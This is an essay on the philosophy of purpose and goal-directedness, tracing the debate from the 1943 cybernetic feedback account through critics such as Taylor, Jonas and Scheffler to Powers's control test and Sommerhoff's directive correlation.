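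He contrasted this patient with one who had tabes dorsalis, a late effect of syphilis that damages the part of the spinal cord that receives sensations from the body. The second patient's muscles are strong, but he can't feel where his legs are. He walks looking at the ground, throwing each leg forward, and if someone blindfolds him, he totters and falls.

Purpose tremor is weaker evidence for the feedback hypothesis than Wiener claimed when he called it "a most significant confirmation." It shows that a human movement can look like a badly adjusted feedback system, but Rosenblueth and Wiener themselves wrote in 1945 that different physical structures can produce the same output from the same input. The patient with tabes is more direct evidence, because he loses control of his legs when his disease removes one source of feedback, and his eyesight partly makes up for the loss.

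Wiener also had to explain why tremors differ. The tremor of Parkinson's disease is usually worst at rest and often eases when the patient starts a task, so some surgeons with the disease still operate well. Wiener suggested that the body, like the ship, needs more than one kind of feedback. Voluntary feedback guides a particular task, and postural feedback maintains muscle tone. He attributed purpose tremor to a failure of voluntary feedback and Parkinson's disease to a failure of postural feedback.

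### Does the future cause anything?

Feedback suggests a straightforward answer to the worry about backward causation. The torpedo turns because of signals it has already received from the ship, not because of the later collision. Likewise, Wiener's anti-aircraft device predicted an aircraft's position from its past track, and the calculation was the same whether or not the aircraft ever got there.

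Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that purposefulness, as they defined it, is "quite independent of causality, initial or final". They held that causality is a one-way functional relationship, while teleology concerns behavior. They added that a teleological system can be as deterministic as any other, since teleology excludes only behavior without feedback.

Nahas finds it puzzling that the paper calls purpose independent of causality, and considers three interpretations. The authors may have meant to replace one-way causation with the circular causation of a feedback loop, but their claim covers all purposeful behavior, including the snake's strike, which has no loop. They may have meant that purpose is a useful description and not a causal explanation. Nahas thinks it most likely that they assigned causes to the functional method and purposes to the behavioristic one. Saying that a future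 goal causes present behavior would then confuse the two methods.

That interpretation fits the paper's closing sentences best, but it makes the authors' answer weaker than their own theory allows. Separating purposes from causes rules out backward causation by definition but doesn't explain why the torpedo turned. The feedback loop explains the turn through causes that all came before it.

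## What did the first critics of the feedback account object to?

Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, found the 1943 paper's definitions far too loose. He thought the paper was worth a close examination because Wiener had written in *Cybernetics* (1948) that he and Rosenblueth had seen it as a program for a large body of experimental work and had thought its topic would suit the research institute they hoped to found. The October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science* carried Taylor's comments, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and Taylor's rejoinder. Walter Buckley reprinted papers from the debate in his 1968 reader, *Systems Research for Behavioral Science*.

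### Definitions that let in too much

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, first objected to the 1943 paper's definition of behavior as any change in an object with respect to its surroundings. He pointed out that, by this definition, a still object "behaves" whenever the things around it move. A milestone beside a road behaves each time a car passes, because its distance from the car changes. This flaw seems harmless at first, since the 1943 paper calls only active behavior purposeful and the milestone supplies no energy for the change.

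The definition of a goal has more serious problems. Rosenblueth and colleagues had defined it as a final condition in which the object has a definite correlation with another object or event, but Taylor noted that they never said what "correlation" meant. In the broad sense, it can be any mutual relation between two things, while in a narrower sense the relation has to be constant, like that between the two hands of a clock. Taylor assumed they meant the broad sense and thought the choice made no difference to their argument.

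A firework shows how little either sense excludes. It supplies its own energy and bursts at a definite distance from the church steeple, so the burst is a goal in the broad sense. The narrower sense excludes the steeple, because a dozen fireworks will burst at different distances from it. But if they all have the same fuse, they will all burst five seconds after launch, which is a constant correlation with an event, even though nobody thinks a firework is trying to burst after five seconds.

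### The car that chases a man

Rosenblueth and Wiener rejected most of Taylor's criticisms and complained that he seemed to object to nearly everything they had written. They argued that if "purpose" is to mean anything in science, an observer must be able to recognize it from the act, without studying or guessing at the structure of whatever performs the act.

Rosenblueth and Wiener asked the reader to imagine a car following a man along a road to run him down. When the man crosses the road, the car swerves after him. The driver may be a person, or mechanical sense organs and controls may steer the car. Rosenblueth and Wiener saw no important difference between the two cases for someone analyzing the car's behavior, so if the car behaves purposefully with a driver, it also does so without one. Gary Cziko later opened *The Engineering of Purpose*, his chapter on the history of feedback, with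 this example.

The example is persuasive that behavior can be evidence of purpose, since a bystander who shouts a warning doesn't first check whether anyone is at the wheel. But Rosenblueth and Wiener described the car from the start as having the clear purpose of running the man down, and a driver who only wanted to frighten him might steer the same way until the last second.

They also conceded that purpose comes in degrees and depends partly on the observer's own aims, so two observers may reasonably disagree about how purposeful something is. And they dropped the requirement that a purposeful object supply its own energy. A magnetic compass could now qualify, although the Earth's magnetic field supplies the force that swings its needle back to north.

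Allowing passive cases lets the definition include the soaring hawk, which the 1943 scheme oddly excluded. But it also removes the only condition that excluded the milestone, which would now count as purposive when a car parks beside it, because the parked car supplies the final condition the definition still requires.

The compass is also a strange choice because its needle gets around obstacles no better than the iron filings that William James used as his example of something *without* purpose. If someone turns the needle to the east and puts a pin in its way, it presses against the pin, although it could reach north by turning the other way. It is hard to see why a compass should count as purposeful if a marble in a bowl does not.

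### Taylor's own account

Taylor began his rejoinder by acknowledging that the reply had removed some of the difficulties in accepting the feedback view, and that he had criticized that view without saying what he thought purpose was. He did not agree that this omission weakened his criticisms.

He allowed that an observer has to infer other people's purposes from what they do, but an agent doesn't have to infer his own. The driver doesn't need to watch himself swerve to know that he is after the man on the road. This suggests that behavior is evidence of purpose, as a rash is evidence of measles. Rosenblueth and Wiener had a principle for recognizing purpose, but it doesn't follow that purpose is just the behavior by which we recognize it.

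On Taylor's own account, someone acts purposively when they want something that has not yet happened, believe that a course of action will bring it about, and act for that reason. He credited the idea to a 1926 analysis by the philosopher C. J. Ducasse, and it is close to Hempel and Oppenheim's explanation of why the woman runs for her train. Taylor did not require the desire or the belief to be conscious. A man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it.

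The chair example makes Taylor's account more realistic, but it also makes machines harder to exclude. If a man can show a belief by sitting down, it is unclear why a torpedo doesn't show one by turning toward a ship. Taylor could answer that the man is surprised when the chair gives way and can say afterwards what he had assumed. This answer works well for people, but less well for a spider repairing its web and not at all for a tadpole, so Taylor's account leaves much of biology's purposive language unexplained.

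Taylor also argued from history that the facts about self-correcting devices were not new in 1943. Perry had discussed the thermostat and the steam-engine governor in 1917 without accepting that they have purposes. In 1914, Stevenson Smith had described many examples of regulation in behavior and called them "auto-adjustment", with no mention of purpose. So people could accept the facts without using the word "purpose", and Rosenblueth and Wiener needed a further reason to use it. Their reason was that it let scientists study people and machines by the same methods.

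He also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without implicitly relying on human purposes. A torpedo's successful run ends with both a damaged ship and a destroyed torpedo. We call the first result the goal and the second a side effect, perhaps only because we know what navies use torpedoes for. Feedback is a better basis for the distinction, because the signals that steer the torpedo come from the ship, and nothing in the torpedo measures how close it is to destroying itself. This is an advantage of the 1943 theory over defining a goal only as a "final condition", but it depends on knowing what steers the torpedo.

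### A choice of means

In *Purposive Behavior and Cybernetics* (1950), C. West Churchman and Russell Ackoff, two philosophers who became leading figures in operations research, proposed a stricter test of purpose, still based on behavior. They held that purpose requires a choice among alternative means. A torpedo varies its course, but the ship's position determines every turn, whereas Romeo, faced with a wall, could either climb it or look for a gate.

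In *Towards a System of Systems Concepts*, Ackoff (1971) later refined the distinction. A heater with a thermostat reacts differently to different events but has only one reaction to any particular event. Ackoff called such a system "state-maintaining". A purposeful system can reach the same outcome in different ways under the same conditions, and can also change the outcome it pursues while conditions stay the same.

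This test works well on the familiar examples. Thorndike's kitten claws, then bites, then squeezes, all in the same cage, and no ordinary thermostat does anything like that. But an engineer could make the torpedo pass the test just by adding a device that picks at random between approaching the ship from the left and from the right. The torpedo would then reach the same outcome in two ways under the same conditions, yet few people would say that it had started choosing.

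"The same conditions" is also unclear. If the kitten's nervous system is as mechanical as Tolman thought, it claws at one moment and bites at the next because something inside it has changed. Its conditions are the same only if we leave out its internal state. The torpedo's random device is also part of its internal state, so Churchman and Ackoff would have to explain why one kind of internal change is a choice and the other isn't.

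### Serving a purpose and having one

In a 1953 critique of cybernetics, the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that its founders had confused serving a purpose with having one, and he thought better tests of behavior would not help. A torpedo's steering helps it serve the navy's purpose, but the torpedo has no purpose of its own. Nahas, who also ties goals to agents, finds a similar idea in several continental philosophers of the period.

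Jonas's reason was that living things have needs. A torpedo can lie in a storeroom for years and still be a torpedo, whereas an animal dies if it stops taking in food and rebuilding its body. Because the animal's existence depends on what it does, it has a stake in the result. A mechanism connects the torpedo's sensing of the ship to its movement toward it, but hitting the ship is neither good nor bad for the torpedo.

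This argument applies to the feedback account even though nobody had claimed that torpedoes are alive. Engineers can give a torpedo sharper sensors, faster corrections and better predictions without bringing it any closer to having something at stake. So if a goal is a system's own only when the result matters to that system, feedback is not enough to give a system goals of its own.

The torpedo's behavior is still directed at the ship, and Jonas's argument doesn't apply to purpose in that sense. The 1943 paper's only mistake is calling the torpedo's purpose "intrinsic", a word that also suggests the goal is the torpedo's own.

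An animal's needs also explain less than Jonas wanted about which goals it has. A Pacific salmon swims upriver to spawn and dies soon afterwards. The swimming is clearly goal-directed, yet it does nothing to keep the salmon alive. Jonas could say that only a creature with needs can have goals, but that some of its goals may go beyond those needs. We would then still require another theory to explain which goals it has.

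A harder case for Jonas is a robot that must keep finding fuel and replacing its worn parts, or else fall apart. If that gives the robot a stake, then having a stake depends on how a system is organized, and an engineer could in principle build a system that has one. Later philosophers took this view when they based functions on self-maintenance. If the robot still has no stake, then Jonas must require something more, presumably feeling. *Naturalized Teleology* (2023) suggests that he would have denied that the robot has a stake, since he thought that the evidence for teleology lies in phenomenology, the study of experience as we live it, and not in scientific explanation. Rosenblueth and Wiener had excluded that kind of evidence from the start, so neither side could have convinced the other.

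Some of what Jonas meant by a stake does show up in behavior, though. In Adams and Dickinson's experiment, rats worked less for food that had been followed by illness. A torpedo doesn't change its target because of past results. An engineer could build a machine that did, but it would need more than a loop that corrects its course.

### Can an observer tell that feedback is there?

The cyberneticists' early critics objected to treating animals and machines as closed boxes and to the word "teleological". Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, noticed that these critics, like the cyberneticists, largely took the idea of feedback itself for granted.

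Rosenblueth and colleagues had said that negative feedback controls an object by its margin of error in relation to a goal. In his first paper, Taylor tried to express the same idea by saying that the effects of an object's behavior act back on it to oppose whatever it is doing. But his version leaves out the goal. When a pan of milk boils over and puts out the gas flame, the flame's effects oppose what the flame was doing, even though there is no goal and therefore no error.

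The problem Wimsatt raised is that an observer cannot tell from a system's inputs and outputs alone whether it contains feedback. *The Engineering of Purpose* describes undersea telephone amplifiers that can illustrate this. Their vacuum tubes weakened year by year, and the amplifiers had to work on the ocean floor for perhaps twenty years without repair. Harold Black, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, solved the problem of weakening tubes in 1927 by building in far more amplification than he needed and using negative feedback to throw most of it away.

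When an undersea cable is first laid, a plain amplifier without feedback can give the same output as one of Black's. Their outputs diverge only as the tubes age. When the tubes have lost half their strength, the plain amplifier's output has halved, while the feedback amplifier's may have fallen by less than a tenth, as the output of Wiener's motor may under a heavy load.

An observer who waits long enough can therefore tell the two amplifiers apart. But suppose an engineer adds a timer to the plain amplifier that raises the power a little each year to match the expected aging of the tubes. It still has no feedback, because nothing in it measures its own output, yet its record over twenty years could be identical to that of Black's amplifier. The observer could swap in a tube that has aged too early and see which amplifier's output stays steady. That would be good evidence, but it would require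 opening the casing, and a third amplifier might pass the same test without measuring its output, by using a sensor that tests each tube directly and adjusts the power to suit.

This is a serious difficulty for Rosenblueth and Wiener. They had told Taylor that purpose must be recognizable from the act and not from the structure of the actor, but whether a device contains a feedback loop is a fact about its structure. If they opened the casing and traced the loop, they would have to give up the principle behind the car example. If they instead defined goal-directed behavior by how well it holds up against disturbances, whatever the mechanism, the amplifier with the timer would also count, at least for as long as its tubes aged on schedule.

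## What if the goal does not exist, or several goals fit the same behavior?

In *Thoughts on Teleology* (1958), the Harvard philosopher Israel Scheffler raised two objections to the 1943 paper's definition of a goal. He argued that the thing an animal or person is after may not exist, and that many different goals can fit the same behavior.

### The missing mouse

Scheffler's example is the cat at an empty mousehole. People also look for things that aren't there, as in Perry's case of the missing pin, and Taylor had used the point against Rosenblueth and Wiener in 1950. The objection goes as follows:

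1. By the 1943 definition, a goal is a final condition in which the behaving object has a definite correlation with another object or event.
2. Nothing can be correlated with an object that doesn't exist.
3. The cat is waiting to catch a mouse, but there is no mouse in the hole.
4. So the cat has a goal that the definition doesn't allow it to have, and purpose can't be a relation to an actual object.

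The clause requiring another object or event fails. A defender could say that the cat is related to a mouse somewhere else, but this wouldn't help with an alchemist who spends his life looking for the philosopher's stone, a substance supposed to turn lead into gold that has never existed. The defender could also say that the other object is the hole, which does exist, but the cat has already reached it, so if being at the hole were the goal, the cat would have nothing left to wait for.

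Adding feedback doesn't save the definition either, because a mouse that isn't there sends no signals. By contrast, a torpedo that misses its ship is still connected to the ship by the signals it received from it along the way.

### Too many goals

The second objection applies even when the cat succeeds:

1. By the 1943 definition, any final condition that includes a definite correlation can be a goal.
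2. When a piece of behavior ends, the object has such correlations with many things at once. A cat that catches a mouse in the kitchen ends up touching the mouse, but it also ends up a foot from the wall and ten feet from its bowl.
3. The definition doesn't say which of these correlations matters.
4. So it doesn't tell us what the cat's goal was.

The problem here is that the phrase "a definite correlation" doesn't specify which correlation. Feedback can show that the mouse is the cat's goal, just as it showed that the ship was the torpedo's, but it doesn't help when the hole is empty.

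Scheffler later turned the two objections into a dilemma for Braithwaite, whose definition relied on observing how similar behavior had reached its goal in the past. According to Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, Scheffler suggested that Braithwaite could stop requiring the behavior to reach its goal. This would solve the problem of the missing mouse, because the cat at the empty hole would then count as goal-directed. But it would make the problem of multiple goals worse, because the cat's crouching fits the goal of catching a bird just as well as the goal of catching a mouse, and nothing comes out of the hole to show which goal the cat has.

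### What would the cat do if a mouse came out?

A natural reply is to replace the actual mouse with a possible one. On this view, the cat is waiting for a mouse if it *would* chase a mouse that came out. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield suggested in 1976 that theories of this kind needed this change.

The reply deals with the missing mouse because a claim about what the cat would do doesn't require a mouse to be there. The claim is still about behavior, and an experimenter can check it by releasing a mouse. Accepting the reply means giving up the idea that an observer can always discover the goal just by watching, but James's comparison of Romeo with the iron filings had already made that idea hard to defend.

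The reply works less well when several goals fit the same behavior. The same cat would probably chase a bird that came out of the hole, or a piece of string. It might also chase a mouse that woke it from a nap on the sofa, although a sleeping cat isn't waiting for anything. A cat is ready to chase many things, and we can't use the reply to tell which of them it is after now.

The words "would chase" are also a problem. A cat waiting for a mouse might run away if a dog walked in just as the mouse came out. So we have to say that the cat would chase the mouse if nothing interfered. But if interference means anything that stops the cat from pursuing its goal, we have only said that the cat would pursue its goal unless something stopped it. Tugby argues that the obvious versions of this reply either have counterexamples or become vacuous.

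He also points out that philosophers ran into very similar difficulties when they tried to define dispositions, such as fragility, by what would happen in certain conditions. Some of them concluded that dispositions are real properties that we can't reduce to anything simpler, and Tugby explores the same idea for goal-directedness. On this view the cat would still have its goal, but we would have to give up on defining goals in terms that don't already involve purpose.

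The alchemist also remains a problem, as does an inventor trying to build a perpetual-motion machine. No physically possible conditions would let the inventor succeed, so a definition based on what would happen in the right conditions either implies that the inventor has no goal or depends on what would happen if the laws of physics were different.

### A goal inside the system

A different reply is that the goal is already inside the system. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, another chapter of Cziko's *The Things We Do*, illustrates this with a car's cruise control. When the driver presses a button at 65 miles per hour, the device stores a signal that represents that speed. A comparator then subtracts the measured speed from the stored one, and the difference controls the throttle. At 70 miles per hour the difference is −5, so the device reduces the fuel.

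Suppose the car now climbs a hill so steep that it can't go faster than 50. The goal is still 65, because the stored signal hasn't changed. The goal is also clearly a speed and not, for example, a rate of fuel use, because the comparator receives a signal about speed. So the reply appears to meet both objections.

Engineers call the stored signal a reference signal. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, wrote that "another name for a natural reference signal is purpose." He thought one of Wiener's diagrams had misled psychologists by labeling the reference signal an input. That label suits a cruise control, which has a button for setting the speed, but a human driver has no such button. A passenger can ask the driver to slow down, but something inside the driver determines whether the request has any effect.

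Under this reply, the definition is no longer purely behavioral, because whether a device stores a reference signal is a fact about its structure, as is whether it has a feedback loop.

It is also unclear how the reply applies to the cat. Even if some pattern of activity in the cat's brain plays the role of the stored 65, we would still have to say what makes it stand for a mouse rather than for any small gray thing that moves. In the cruise control, the stored 65 stands for a speed because of its connection to the speedometer, but the cat's brain has no connection to a mouse that isn't there. We started by asking how the cat's behavior can be related to an absent mouse, and now we have to ask the same thing about its brain.

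### Powers's test

Powers thought an observer can detect a reference signal by its effects. If a system is holding a quantity at a reference value, its actions will cancel most of the effect of disturbances to that quantity. An observer can therefore find out what the system is controlling by disturbing different quantities and seeing which ones barely change.

Suppose a rat gets a food pellet for every 10 presses of a lever and presses 20 times a minute, so it gets 2 pellets a minute. It might be controlling its rate of pressing or its food supply. If it is controlling its food supply, Powers's equations predict that it will press 40 times a minute when each pellet requires 20 presses. If each pellet still requires 10 presses but the experimenter adds a free pellet every minute, the rat should press only 10 times a minute, and with 2 free pellets a minute it should stop. Powers noted that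 animals do press faster when food requires more presses, and press less when they get free food.

How much of a disturbance the system cancels depends on its loop gain. This is the size of its response to a change in the quantity, multiplied by the effect of that response on the quantity. When the feedback is negative, the loop gain *G* is a negative number, and

remaining change = change without control / (1 − *G*)

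Powers estimated that *G* was typically −30 or stronger in the people he studied, so only about 3 percent of a disturbance got through.

His test for the controlled quantity works like this:

1. Guess which quantity the system is controlling.
2. Disturb that quantity.
3. Calculate how much it would vary if the system's actions were unrelated to the disturbances.
4. Measure how much it actually varies. If it varies about as much as the calculation predicts, the guess was wrong, so try another quantity.
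5. If it varies much less, stop the system from sensing the quantity. If the guess was right, the system will lose control of it.

Powers tried this on people who watched four short bars of light, or cursors, side by side on a screen. A computer moved each cursor up and down with its own random disturbance. The person held a handle that moved all four cursors by the same amount, the first and third in one direction and the second and fourth in the other. Powers asked each person to pick one cursor and hold it steady.

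Powers gave each cursor a stability score, which is zero if the cursor varies as much as predicted and negative if it varies less. A cursor that someone was controlling typically scored between −4 and −9. The others scored between −1 and 1 in short runs and close to 0 in ten-minute runs. When he covered the controlled cursor with a strip of cardboard, the person lost control of it, whereas covering the other cursors made no difference.

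He then asked people to hold some other feature of the display constant, without telling them which. One possibility was to keep the first and fourth cursors level. Suppose the disturbances alone would put the first cursor at 3 and the fourth at −1. Moving the handle to −2 lowers the first by 2 and raises the fourth by 2, so both end up at 1. If the first disturbance then rises to 7, moving the handle to −4 brings both cursors to 3. Neither cursor passes the test on its own, because each one moves, but the gap between them does, because it stays at zero.

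Powers counted 16 features that a person could control with the same handle, though only one at a time. This is a laboratory version of the multiple-goals objection, and his test identifies the right goal. An observer could learn very little from the handle's movements alone. They had a correlation of more than 0.99 with the hidden disturbance and usually less than 0.1 with the quantity the person was controlling, so an observer who looked for whatever correlated most closely with the behavior would have picked the disturbance.

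The experiment also partly addresses Wimsatt's worry that inputs and outputs can't reveal feedback. The computer's random sequence took 37,000 hours to repeat, so nobody could have matched it with a fixed schedule, as the amplifier with the timer did. People could also sense the disturbances only through the cursors. Outside a laboratory, though, an observer rarely knows so much about what a system can sense.

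The test keeps to a behavioral definition, because every measurement comes from outside the person. Its main weakness is that it can only detect goals that the system is good at achieving. The light-seeking machine whose swings keep growing increases its own error, so it would get a positive score and appear not to be seeking the light. The philosopher Lowell Nissen criticized this kind of weakness in earlier theories, which he called "trial and success" theories.

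The missing mouse is also still a problem. If an experimenter pushes the cat away from the hole and it returns, that is good evidence that the cat is keeping its place there, but not that it is waiting for a mouse. The experimenter also can't disturb the distance between the cat and the mouse, because there is no mouse.

### Quantities that move together

Powers could tell the cursors apart because each one had its own disturbance. If the first and third had shared a disturbance, they would always have moved together, since the handle moved both in the same direction. They would have had identical scores, and the first four steps of the test couldn't have shown which one the person was holding steady.

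The cardboard strip might have shown which cursor the person was watching. If covering the first cursor ruined the person's control and covering the third did not, it must have been the first. But someone who lost sight of the first cursor might switch to the third, and then it would be unclear whether the goal had been to steady the first cursor or to steady either of them. If two quantities always move together and the system senses both in the same way, the test can't separate them.

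Many quantities in nature usually go together but can vary separately. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mistakes in Action* that organisms depend on such pairs. Food takes hours to reach an animal's tissues, so an animal that kept eating until its tissues had enough would eat far too much. Instead, it stops partly because its stomach stretches. Blood clotting also starts indirectly. Blood cells called platelets respond to a short, repeated sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that an injury exposes to the blood, rather than to the injury itself.

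For Hill and colleagues, the stretched stomach and the amino-acid sequence are markers. They hold that markers, not the goal itself, start and stop goal-directed actions. They define a marker as a feature of the thing the behavior is directed at, or something systematically associated with that thing, that the organism could use to reach its goal. They leave open whether platelets *have* a goal and claim only that clotting is goal-directed.

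A system that relies on markers can make mistakes. Platelets can meet the same amino-acid sequence on a fatty deposit in an artery and form a dangerous clot where there is no injury. Some harmful bacteria smell like food to the worm *C. elegans*, which approaches them and risks infection, although it can learn to avoid the smell.

Markers plausibly explain the cat's behavior, since the smell of mice may keep it at the hole and can linger after the mouse has gone. But they raise the multiple-goals objection again, because we need a reason to say that the cat is after the mouse and not the smell. Markers alone can't supply that reason, since their definition already refers to what the behavior is directed at.

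Hill and colleagues face this question when they discuss autoimmune disease, in which the immune system attacks the body's own cells. The philosophers Mohan Matthen and Edwin Levy had argued that Nagel's theory would have to count destroying the body as the immune system's goal. Hill and colleagues answer that the immune system's goal is still to destroy infections. It attacks the wrong cells because they carry a marker it can't distinguish from that of an infection.

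That verdict seems right, but it comes from a standard of correctness based on what the organism needs to survive, not from the immune system's behavior, which here consists of attacks on healthy cells. Hill and colleagues think scientists can observe and test whether an action meets this standard. Even so, the standard goes beyond a purely behavioral definition, because it depends on what is good for the organism as well as on what the organism does.

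Markers also don't help with the alchemist. Something can be a marker for mice because mice exist and it is systematically associated with them, but nothing has ever been systematically associated with the philosopher's stone. It is hard to say what the alchemist is looking for without mentioning what he believes.

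## How does Sommerhoff's directive correlation define goal-directedness?

In *Analytical biology*, Sommerhoff (1950) proposed a definition of goal-directedness that needs neither a feedback loop nor a stored goal. He tried to define the apparent purposiveness of living things exactly, using only physical variables and the times at which they take their values. According to Stern (2020), in *A Sharper Image*, he regarded goal-directedness as an objective property of a system, which an observer can discover from the system's behavior over time without assuming conscious purposes or hidden mental states.

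### The definition

Sommerhoff called his central concept directive correlation. It relates four things at three successive times, t₀, t₁ and t₂:

- The *coenetic variable* is an event or condition at t₀. Its name comes from a Greek word for "common", because it is a common cause of the next two items.
- The *response* is what the system does at t₁.
- The *environmental condition* is the state of the relevant surroundings, also at t₁.
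- The *focal condition* is the outcome at t₂.

The response is directively correlated with the environmental condition, with respect to the focal condition, if the coenetic variable has a range of possible values, including its actual one, for which three things are true:

1. Changing the coenetic variable from one value to another changes both the response and the environmental condition.
2. Each response, together with the environmental condition that occurs with it, brings about the focal condition.
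3. A response from one case, combined with the environmental condition from another, would not bring it about.

The third requirement excludes outcomes that would happen anyway. For example, an hour will pass whatever an animal does, but its passing isn't a goal of the animal's behavior.

### Two guns

A numerical example, which is not Sommerhoff's, illustrates the definition. A target moves away from its starting point at 1, 2 or 3 meters per second. A shell will land ten seconds later, when the target will be at 10, 20 or 30 meters. One gun always aims at 20 meters. The other measures the target's speed before firing and aims at the distance the target will cover in ten seconds.

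| Target's speed | Target's position on impact | Fixed gun's aim | Fixed gun's result | Tracking gun's aim | Tracking gun's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | miss | 10 | hit |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | hit | 20 | hit |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | miss | 30 | hit |

The coenetic variable is the target's speed when the tracking gun measures it. The response is the gun's aim, the environmental condition is the position the target is on course to reach, and the focal condition is a hit. Three possible aims and three possible positions make nine combinations. Only three result in a hit, and the tracking gun produces exactly those three.

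If the target moves at speed 2, both guns aim at 20 and hit. An observer who saw only that shot could not tell them apart, just as nobody can tell Romeo from the iron filings until there is a wall in the way. More hits wouldn't help if the target never changed speed. The fixed gun could hit every time and still fail the first requirement, because its aim doesn't depend on the target's speed.

The definition therefore concerns what *would* happen at other values of the coenetic variable. The tracking gun has its directive correlation even if nobody ever fires it at a target moving at speed 3. Tugby mentions Sommerhoff among the theorists who added constraints about possibilities or mechanisms to definitions based on behavior.

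### Degree, time and adaptation

Sommerhoff measured the degree of directive correlation by the range of values over which the match holds. Suppose the tracking gun can't shoot further than 20 meters. It still hits at speeds 1 and 2, but it has a lower degree of directive correlation than a gun that also hits at speed 3.

An observer can therefore measure the range by changing the target's speed until the gun starts to miss. But this measure can be used to compare two systems only when they face the same kind of variation. If one gun can hit targets at more speeds and another can hit them in stronger winds, the definition provides no common scale for deciding which is more goal-directed.

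Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, treat Sommerhoff's plasticity as all-or-none, so that a system either can or can't reach its goal from a variety of starting points. They object that on a line or a flat surface with no barriers, even something that moves at random will eventually reach the goal. This is a good objection to plasticity defined this way, but it doesn't apply to directive correlation. If a bacterium wanders at random, moving the sugar doesn't change the direction of the bacterium's steps, so it fails the first requirement even if it reaches the sugar.

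Lee and McShea prefer to measure how much a greater starting distance lengthens the path to the goal, compared with a direct route. They applied their measures to bacteria swimming toward a chemical attractant and to a person following a heat gradient. Two bacteria could both find sugar from anywhere in a dish, one by a fairly straight path and the other after a long detour. They would score the same on Sommerhoff's measure, the range of starting points, but differently on Lee and McShea's.

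The same definition covers behavior, learning and evolution because the time between the coenetic variable and the response can vary. In ordinary behavior the interval is short, as when the gun measures a speed and then fires. In learning it can last for much of an animal's life. For example, Thorndike's trained kitten goes straight to the loop that opens its cage. The way the cage was built explains both what the kitten learned last week and what opens the door today. If the builder had used a lever instead, the kitten would have learned to press it.

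In evolution the interval covers many generations. A snowshoe hare's coat turns white in winter because, over thousands of years of snowy winters, hares that turned white were more likely to survive. The same climate still brings snow today, so the coat matches the ground. The match can fail if the climate warms within a few decades. The hares still turn white at the usual time, but they stand out against bare ground. The tracking gun misses for the same reason if its target speeds up after the measurement.

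Sommerhoff defined an organism's feature or response as adapted to an environmental condition, with respect to some outcome, if the two are directively correlated for that outcome. For example, the hare's coat is adapted to the snow with respect to escaping predators.

Sommerhoff's definition distinguishes adaptation from a lucky fit. A brown moth that lands on a brown fence is well hidden, but its color is not adapted to the fence. The moth is brown because its ancestors rested on bark, and it would still be brown if the fence were blue. On this account, a claim that something is adapted must also specify both an environment and an outcome. Natural selection explains how the hare's coat came to match the snow, but the definition doesn't mention selection, so a reflex or a learned habit can be an adaptation in the same sense.

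### Matching without a feedback loop

The definition does not require the system to receive a signal from the goal while it is acting. The tracking gun, for example, measures the target once, fires, and receives no information about where the shell is going.

Sommerhoff's definition therefore easily covers the striking snake, which was a problem for the 1943 paper. The coenetic variable is the frog's position just before the strike, which determines both where the frog will be a fraction of a second later and where the snake strikes. If the frog had been further to the left, the snake would have struck further to the left. It doesn't matter whether the snake can correct the strike once it has begun.

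Systems with feedback can also satisfy the definition. In the heated room described earlier, a heater that never switched off would keep the room 25 degrees warmer than the air outside. To keep an average of 20 degrees indoors, the heater has to run for this fraction of each hour:

fraction = (20 − outdoor temperature) / 25

The heater has to run for 0.6 of the hour when it is 5 degrees outside, and for 0.8 at 0 degrees. A cold front is the coenetic variable because it increases both the room's heat loss and, through the thermostat, the heater's running time. Running time matches heat loss down to about 5 below zero, where the heater has to run all the time. At 10 below, it would have to run for 1.2 of the hour, so the focal condition fails. The formula gives the range of the directive correlation without describing the loop that produces it.

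The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby and the engineer Roger Conant went further in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970), where they argued that feedback from errors is the inferior method. They give the example of a cow. A center in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat, but only after its blood has become colder. When ice-cold air blows past the cow, however, its brain temperature rises without first falling, because nerves in the skin detect the cold air and the body responds before there is an error to correct. Conant and Ashby conclude that a regulator that responds only to errors can never remove all variation in the outcome, whereas one that responds to the cause of the disturbance could in principle do so.

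Sommerhoff's definition also helps distinguish the timed undersea amplifier, which illustrated Wimsatt's problem, from one with feedback. If the coenetic variable is the year of installation, the timed amplifier's power setting is directively correlated with the condition of its tubes. Installing it five years later would make its tubes stronger today and its timer's setting lower, so the output would be the same. If the coenetic variable is instead a manufacturing fault that makes the tubes age early, the timer doesn't respond, and the power setting no longer matches the tubes' condition. The feedback amplifier compensates in both cases. An observer can therefore say that it copes with more kinds of variation without deciding which device "really" has feedback.

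### Ashby's version

Between 1958 and 1963, Ashby tried to express directive correlation in set theory, in algebra and for a machine at equilibrium, according to the index of his journal reproduced in ashby.info's *Directive correlation (Sommerhoff)*.

In their 1970 paper, Conant and Ashby call Sommerhoff's formulation perhaps the most general account of regulation and say that it has "withstood" twenty years of scrutiny. They describe a hunter shooting at a passing pheasant. The disturbances, *D*, are variations in the bird's angle of approach, the wind's direction, and the hunter's position. They correspond to Sommerhoff's coenetic variable. They affect both the regulator, *R* (what happens in the hunter's brain), and the rest of the system, *S* (which includes the movement of the bird and the gun). *R* and *S* together determine the outcome. *G* is the set of good outcomes, in which the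 shot hits the bird.

Let φ(*d*) be what disturbance *d* produces in the rest of the system, ρ(*d*) what it produces in the regulator, and ψ the rule that combines the two into an outcome. Then the regulator is good if

ψ(ρ(*d*), φ(*d*)) is in *G*, for every *d* in *D*

For the tracking gun, φ and ρ both multiply the target's speed by ten, and ψ gives a hit when the two results are equal. The notation also works for variables that can't be measured on a scale, such as species of fish, and for regulators whose action depends on memory.

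When Conant and Ashby prove the theorem in their title, though, they use a different test of success. The regulator now succeeds if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as small as possible, whether or not every outcome is in *G*. Entropy here measures how widely the outcomes are scattered, and it is zero if the outcome is always the same. They prove that the simplest regulator that minimizes entropy must choose its action as a function of what the rest of the system does. In that limited sense, its behavior is a model of the system's behavior.

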